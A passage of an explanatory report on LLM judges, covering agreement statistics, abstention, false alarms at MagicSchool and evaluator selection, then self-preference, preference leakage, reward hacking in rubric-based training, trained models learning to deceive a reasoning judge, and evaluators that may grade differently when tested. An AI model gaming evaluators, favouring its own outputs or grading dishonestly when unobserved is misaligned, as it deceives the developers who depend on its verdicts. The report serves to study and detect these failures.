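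The developer can add terms for individual items or for length. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, with their probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that this helps when data are noisy or scarce, as trusted labels usually are. The model can also treat each grader as a member of a group, such as humans or evaluators, so that estimates for a grader with few scores also draw on the others' scores.

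In one worked example with simulated data, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, meaning that evaluators and people agreed less than expected by chance. Most of the disagreement came from evaluators giving consistently lower scores than people. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency, agreement rose substantially. A developer looking only at alpha would have rejected such an evaluator, but could still use it to rank models, because uniformly low scores have little effect on rankings.

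The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show how to apply the method but not how well it works on real evaluators. The model's estimates also don't show whether the people or the evaluators are scoring correctly. But if the developer includes trusted labels as a grader, differences from that grader become estimates of error.

An evaluator's preference for length is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds the preference in the trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of length from an evaluator's verdicts on sets of seven answers. Recovery of the two best answers fell from 58% to 52%, because longer answers ranked higher in the reference ranking. GPT-4 had produced that ranking and may itself favour detail, but the same thing happened with human scores of summaries.

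### Letting an evaluator abstain

In selective evaluation, the evaluator gives a verdict only when it is confident enough, and otherwise abstains or passes the item to a stronger evaluator or a person. Trusted labels show how confident is confident enough:

1. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%.
2. The evaluator grades the labelled items and reports its confidence in each verdict.
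3. For each possible cut-off, the developer counts the mistakes among the verdicts above it and computes an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. The developer lowers the cut-off until the bound reaches the acceptable rate.

If 200 labelled verdicts clear a cut-off and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the upper bound on the true rate is about 8%, so a developer who can accept 10% can use that cut-off. Strict targets require many labels. Even if none are wrong, about 300 labelled verdicts must clear the cut-off to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

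*Trust or Escalate* (2025) applied this method to a chain of three evaluators, starting with the cheap Mistral 7B and ending with GPT-4. On chatbot comparisons, the chain reached 80% agreement with people while grading 79% of items, and the two cheaper models graded 88% of those. GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. The evaluators' stated confidence was too high. Better estimates came from prompting each model with different annotators' past choices and measuring how much its answers agreed with one another.

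*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages an evaluator's confidence over both orders of a pair of replies. If the evaluator gives reply A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, and the evaluator will probably abstain. With a target error rate of 10%, just under 10% of accepted verdicts were wrong.

Both methods define an error as disagreement with human preferences, so they guarantee that the evaluator matches people, even where people are wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), by the same researchers as *SCOPE*, targets factual correctness instead. When the evaluator's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again. If its confidence is still too low, it flags the item for human review. With a 20% error target, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of trivia questions without searching. The paper's labels came from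 automatic comparison with reference answers, which made them cheaper but less certain than an expert panel's.

All of these guarantees require new items to resemble the labelled ones. Dorner and colleagues warn that dropping the items on which an evaluator abstains can also distort a model's score. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an evaluator gives verdicts only on the 500 easiest, of which the model answered 450 correctly. Even if every verdict is correct, the model appears to score 90% instead of 60%. The developer has to grade the other 500 answers, or at least a random sample of them, some other way.

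### When real failures are rare

A developer who monitors a released product cares less about average accuracy than about precision, the share of flagged items that are real failures. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and an evaluator catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful replies and 999 harmless ones, so its precision is only 8%, although it is about 99% accurate.

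*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model didn't corroborate 94% of them. Analysts had to review flagged failures to decide what to fix in the product, and false alarms were taking up their time.

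The team revised 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure. They rewrote the criteria so that only clear, serious problems counted, chose a model for each evaluator, and ran most evaluators up to five times, flagging a reply only if every run failed it. The table shows results on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
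| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Average accuracy would have been a bad way to judge these changes. The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts in total. After the changes, they raised 45 false alarms. A system that never flagged anything would have missed at least 43 real failures. Counting only known mistakes, both are 99.9% accurate, although only the evaluators would help an analyst find failures.

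Precision alone is also a poor measure, because an evaluator can raise it by flagging almost nothing. The team therefore wrote 570 severe failures that people had confirmed, and the final evaluators caught all of them. However, each evaluator was tested on only 12 to 79 of these cases, and catching 12 out of 12 shows only that the true detection rate is probably above about 74%.

The severe cases also can't show whether moderate failures were missed. If a single run catches a moderate failure 90% of the time, five independent runs all catch it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases and audited the earlier flags partly with fixed rules, so precision on new cases could be lower. Still, precision rose from under 1% to nearly 50%, an improvement too large for these problems to fully explain.

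*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite failure. An evaluator for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that people found. The paper argues that a reported failure rate of zero from such an evaluator gives no information about the true rate. That is right if nobody has measured what share of individual failures the evaluator catches. If trusted labels showed that it catches 20% of them, finding no failures in 1,000 random items would put the true rate below about 1.5%.

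### Choosing among candidates

A developer with several candidate evaluators can first run tests that need no new labels, then use the trusted labels only on the candidates that pass.

1. Decide which mistakes matter, and set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum rate of false alarms.
2. Repeat prompts and swap the order of replies. Reject any evaluator that contradicts itself too often to be as accurate as the work requires, but don't rank the others by consistency.
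3. Run the remaining candidates on items with known answers, including severe planted failures, and on closed-domain items if the work involves source texts. Reject those that clearly fall short, but ignore differences within the margin of error.
4. Run the survivors on real work and record where they disagree. If two of them hardly ever disagree, the cheaper one will usually do.
5. Get trusted labels for a random sample of the disagreements, from experts who don't know which evaluator gave which verdict.
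6. Get trusted labels for a random sample of the items on which the survivors agree.

Google's audit guidance, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, includes some of the same checks, such as repeating runs and comparing at least two models. It also recommends measuring chance-corrected agreement with experts, which is useful here only if the experts' verdicts are good enough to serve as trusted labels.

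Step 5, labelling only the items on which the evaluators disagree, saves the most labels. If two evaluators disagree on 10% of items and the better one is right on 70% of those, about 21 labels are enough to make its lead twice the standard error. Labelling items at random would take about 250, because most of the labels would go to items on which the evaluators agree. If the better one is right on only 60% of disagreements, the developer needs to label about 96 of them. When failures are rare, the developer should count missed failures and false alarms separately and weight them by how much harm each does.

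When more than two evaluators survive, the developer can use the earlier labels to choose which item to label next. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) uses this approach. An expert labels one item at a time, and after each label the method selects the model that looks best so far. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) tested a similar method for choosing among language models. On each of 23 datasets, the method needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative for that dataset. On 17 of them, that alternative was to label the items with the least agreement, which is much easier to set up. Neither paper studied how to choose evaluators, but an evaluator's verdicts are also predictions that can be checked against an expert's labels.

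Step 6 is necessary because disagreements show which evaluator is better but not whether either is good enough. If the two evaluators disagree on a share $d$ of items, the better one is right on a share $q$ of those, and both are right on a share $a$ of the rest, then the better one's accuracy is

$$A = (1-d)\,a + dq$$

With $d = 0.1$, $q = 0.7$ and $a = 0.95$, accuracy is 92.5%. If the labels in step 6 showed that $a$ was only 0.8, accuracy would be 79%, and the developer might have to reject both evaluators.

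The experts may find the disputed items hard too, so they should be able to answer "can't tell". If they can't settle most of the disputes, the developer has no good evidence for preferring either evaluator.

The developer also has to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade cut the pass rate on factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the team had to investigate to find out that the change was in the evaluator rather than the product. Running the new version on items that already have trusted labels would catch a shift that large.

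## Self-preference, gaming and deception by evaluators

An evaluator can pass every test described so far and still mislead the developer who relies on it. It may score its own outputs too highly. A model trained on its verdicts may learn to exploit its mistakes. The evaluator may also grade honestly only when it recognises that it is being tested. Choosing a more capable evaluator doesn't reliably remove any of these risks.

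### Self-preference

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), defined it more loosely, as an evaluator favouring its own text over that of other models or people. Under that definition, a model that writes the best answers and grades them correctly counts as self-preferring.

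Tasks with known answers can show whether an evaluator favours its own answers out of bias or because they are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. The 97% figure does not by itself show good judgement, because an evaluator that always chose its own answer would score the same if it had written the correct answer in 97% of the pairs.

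Even the 86% may not be bias. A model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to see what is wrong with anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the evaluator's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If $s$ is the probability that the evaluator votes for the inferior answer, self-preference is the difference

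$$\Delta = s(\text{its own inferior answer}) - s(\text{another model's inferior answer})$$

| Evaluator and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | $\Delta$, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, exam questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across all the models and tasks, this comparison removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Evaluators that were harder on their own answers, such as GPT-4 on news summaries, raise that average. Some bias remained, often in the larger models. But the two 70-billion-parameter results in the table come from fewer than 60 questions each.

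### Twenty models compared on equally good answers

Most work that developers need graded has no known answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore looked for self-preference between answers of about equal quality. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.
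2. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer both times.
3. Each model also compared equal answers that two other models had written. The researchers picked one answer in each pair as the target and recorded how often the model chose it both times.
4. They subtracted the second share from the first.

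| Model | Chose its own answer | Chose the target answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant difference. A model's bias was not clearly related to the quality of its own answers. Thirteen models picked the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with an obvious winner. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

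A capable evaluator can therefore be biased in either direction. But the results don't establish that more capable evaluators are more biased. Those thirteen models scored between 81% and 87% on the obvious pairs, and each judged only 100 of them, so the apparent differences in their skill could be due to chance.

The method also depends on two other models to decide which answers are equal. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be too hard on its own answers, or those two models may have overrated them.

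The subtraction in step 4 probably doesn't remove the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so the second share is about half of the pairs on which the evaluator's verdict stays the same after a swap, whatever its preferences. An evaluator that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favour itself. This matters for explaining the bias, but either way the evaluator's own answers get extra credit, which is a problem for a developer who is ranking models.

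When evaluators were prompted to choose the better answer on each of five qualities, with the majority deciding the winner, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four biased models. More than half of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat.

### Self-preference in accurate evaluators

High overall accuracy can hide self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had 12 models judge whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 97%. But GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge that failing code would pass when GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 95% accurate, the ratio was 1.8. A developer comparing GPT-5's code with another model's might therefore do better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator,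 even though it is slightly less accurate.

The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code. Its own failures may also involve subtler bugs, though Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they account for difficulty.

Hiding who wrote an answer seems to do little to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight evaluators tested ranked their own medical answers more favourably than outside evaluators did. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced this bias, although the researchers had expected it to grow. Seven of the eight were still biased when the researchers removed the grading criteria.

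### Preference leakage

An evaluator can also show preference leakage, which means favouring models that learned from its outputs (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Preference Leakage*). This can easily happen because developers often train a small model on a stronger model's answers and then use the stronger model to grade it.

The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two copies' answers. The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate with its teacher (the model that wrote its training answers) as evaluator exceeds its average win rate with both evaluators. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons with its teacher as evaluator and 40% with the other model, its score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than the average of 50%. The table shows the average score for each relationship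 between the evaluator and the source of the training data.

| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The evaluator itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the evaluator's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the evaluator's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also depended on the models compared. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers and evaluators, the leakage score was close to zero. Part of the effect comes from style, since rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later run with GPT and Gemini models.

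A developer can't find leakage by asking the evaluator whether it recognises the text, because the evaluators tested did no better than about chance at recognising answers from models trained on their outputs. However, a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three such models had written an answer 82% of the time. Companies also rarely disclose their training data, so a developer may not know which evaluators are related to the models under test.

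### Optimisation against the evaluator

A test measures an evaluator's accuracy on one set of outputs, but training a model on the evaluator's verdicts changes the outputs. Suppose a share $g$ of outputs are correct, and the evaluator passes a share $t$ of correct outputs and $u$ of wrong ones. The share of passed outputs that are correct is

$$\frac{gt}{gt + (1-g)u}$$

Say 10% of outputs are correct, and the evaluator passes 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it passes 95 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so 68% of passed outputs are correct.

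Now suppose training teaches the model to make the kinds of error that the evaluator misses, so that half of the wrong outputs pass. The evaluator passes the same 95 correct outputs but 450 wrong ones, so only 17% of passed outputs are correct. The pass rate has risen from 14% to 54.5%, although the model produces no more correct outputs than before. Even if training had also doubled the share of correct outputs to 20%, only 32% of passed outputs would be correct.

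The evaluator hasn't changed in this example. It would still be 95% accurate on the original test, but it is only 54.5% accurate on the new outputs.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the process by splitting the evaluator's score into three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the evaluator's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Gaming occurs when training raises $B$ without raising $r_{\text{true}}$.

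### What happens in training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* while training a model on medical and science questions. The evaluator rewarded answers for meeting criteria, and three stronger models from different companies checked its verdicts. The researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met that all three stronger models rejected.

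| Evaluator used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three models on 83% of medical verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The two evaluators differed much more in how reliable they remained during training. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes, but they were of much the same kinds, such as giving full credit for a criterion that an answer only partly met.

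An evaluator can apply its criteria accurately and still reward worse answers if the criteria leave something out. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator, strong models that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while strong models without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical consultations, where training raised coverage of the expected content by 5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28. Without the criteria, evaluators from two model families preferred the untrained model.

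A developer can check for gaming by regrading outputs during training with a stronger evaluator from another model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats rising scores from the training evaluator and falling scores from the stronger one as a warning sign. It argues that a fixed bias can't cause this, because it would shift all of an evaluator's scores equally. That is true of general harshness, but not of a bias for or against a particular feature. If answers grow longer during training and the stronger evaluator gives long answers lower scores, its scores could fall while quality improves. Diverging scores show only that the evaluators reward different things, so someone still has to find out which one is right.

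The second evaluator can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small evaluators to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. On a fixed test, the evaluators that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b about as often as those that didn't. The researchers then used both kinds to train other models. Models trained with the non-reasoning evaluators soon scored worse with gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with the reasoning evaluators scored very well by learning to deceive it.

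One of these models, the small Llama 3.1 8B, then won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons that GPT-4.1 judged, although GPT-4.1 was not used in the training. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so this result is only weak evidence that the same outputs would fool evaluators from other companies.

### Evaluators that behave differently when tested

An evaluator that grades honestly during tests but dishonestly when its verdicts matter would be harder to catch, because its good test results would be part of the deception. It would need some way to tell tests from real work.

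Models have some ability to tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may be better at this. The study asked models to spot tests, so it doesn't show that they notice tests unprompted or change their behavior when they do.

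An evaluator's verdicts may also depend on what it is told about their consequences. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three evaluators label the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. One evaluator, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, flagged 33.1% of borderline harmful responses without the sentence, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the release of the model being evaluated to millions of users. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

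The shift looks more like sensitivity to the prompt than a plan. An evaluator responding to the consequences should have become stricter before a release, but this one became more lenient. The researchers also didn't test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence, so some of the shift may have come from adding any sentence to the prompt, whatever it said.

Which of the earlier methods could catch a strategic evaluator depends mainly on whether it can tell that a check is taking place.

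| Method | Could catch dishonest grading if | Would miss it if |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer and closed-domain tests | The items look like real work | The evaluator recognises them as tests |
| Consistency tests | Verdicts change when an item looks like a test | The evaluator is dishonest in a consistent way |
| Comparison with other evaluators | The others are honest and accurate enough | They share its aims or its mistakes |
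| Peer prediction | Lies make other reports harder to predict | Evaluators coordinate, or want something other than the score |
| People with AI assistance | A critic points to an error that people can confirm | The critic misses the error or helps to hide it |
| Trusted labels on real verdicts | The developer picks items at random after grading | Lies are very rare, or experts can't settle the items |

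Checking an evaluator's real verdicts against trusted labels is the most promising way to detect deception, because there is no test for the evaluator to recognise. A random check of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one lie if the evaluator lies on 1% of items, but only a 26% chance if it lies on 0.1%. A developer can improve the odds by checking more of the items where a wrong verdict would do the most harm. A single wrong verdict doesn't prove dishonesty, but a much higher error rate on real work than on test items of similar difficulty is a good reason to investigate.

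Reading the evaluator's reasoning is becoming a weaker check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

Outside reviewers also doubt that current methods would reveal a model with hidden aims. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with their developers'. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review covered Anthropic's models in general,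 not only as evaluators, but a developer who uses such a model for grading also can't be confident that these methods would reveal hidden aims.

### Whether independent evaluators and spot checks are enough

Some people hold that independent evaluators and spot checks keep these risks manageable. The case is strongest for gaming, because its effects can be large. In the worked example, a person who checked 20 outputs that the evaluator had passed would expect to find about 14 correct ones before the gaming and 3 or 4 after it. That drop is hard to miss if the person samples the model's latest outputs and can tell which are correct. Mahmoud and colleagues also caught the weak evaluator's failures without human labels, by using three stronger evaluators, two of them from other companies.

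Independent evaluators help with self-preference too. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five evaluators from different model families reduced self-preference on instruction-following tasks but didn't remove it. The main limit is that evaluators from different companies still share many errors. Preference leakage is another limit, since two evaluators may have learned from the same model without the developer knowing.

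Spot checks are only as reliable as the people doing them. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) warns that reviewers tend to approve whatever the AI decided. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people grew more confident in a model's wrong answers.

Others worry that errors will compound when evaluators help to train the next evaluators. Pombal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which models get better at satisfying their own preferences instead of doing the task. Whether errors keep growing depends on how many of them each generation passes on. Let $e_k$ be the share of items that generation $k$ gets wrong. If the next generation keeps a share $r$ of those errors and adds new ones on a share $n$ of items, then

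$$e_{k+1} = r\,e_k + n$$

With $n = 2\%$, errors level off at 4% if $r = 0.5$ and at 20% if $r = 0.9$. If $r = 1$, they grow by 2 percentage points every generation. Optimisation could increase errors further by raising $n$ as each generation learns to exploit the last.

The preference leakage experiments provide a little evidence about $r$. When a model trained on the evaluator's answers wrote the training data for the next model, the leakage score was 19.3% or 22.3%, compared with 23.6% when the evaluator wrote the data itself. Most of the bias remained after the extra step, but it didn't grow. But these models wrote answers and didn't grade them, and one extra step can't show what would happen over many generations.

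Developers can lower $r$ by correcting each new evaluator with trusted labels that don't depend on earlier evaluators. Spot checks that only measure the errors don't remove them. Trusted labels become harder to get as the work moves beyond what experts can check, so this defence may weaken as developers rely more on evaluators.
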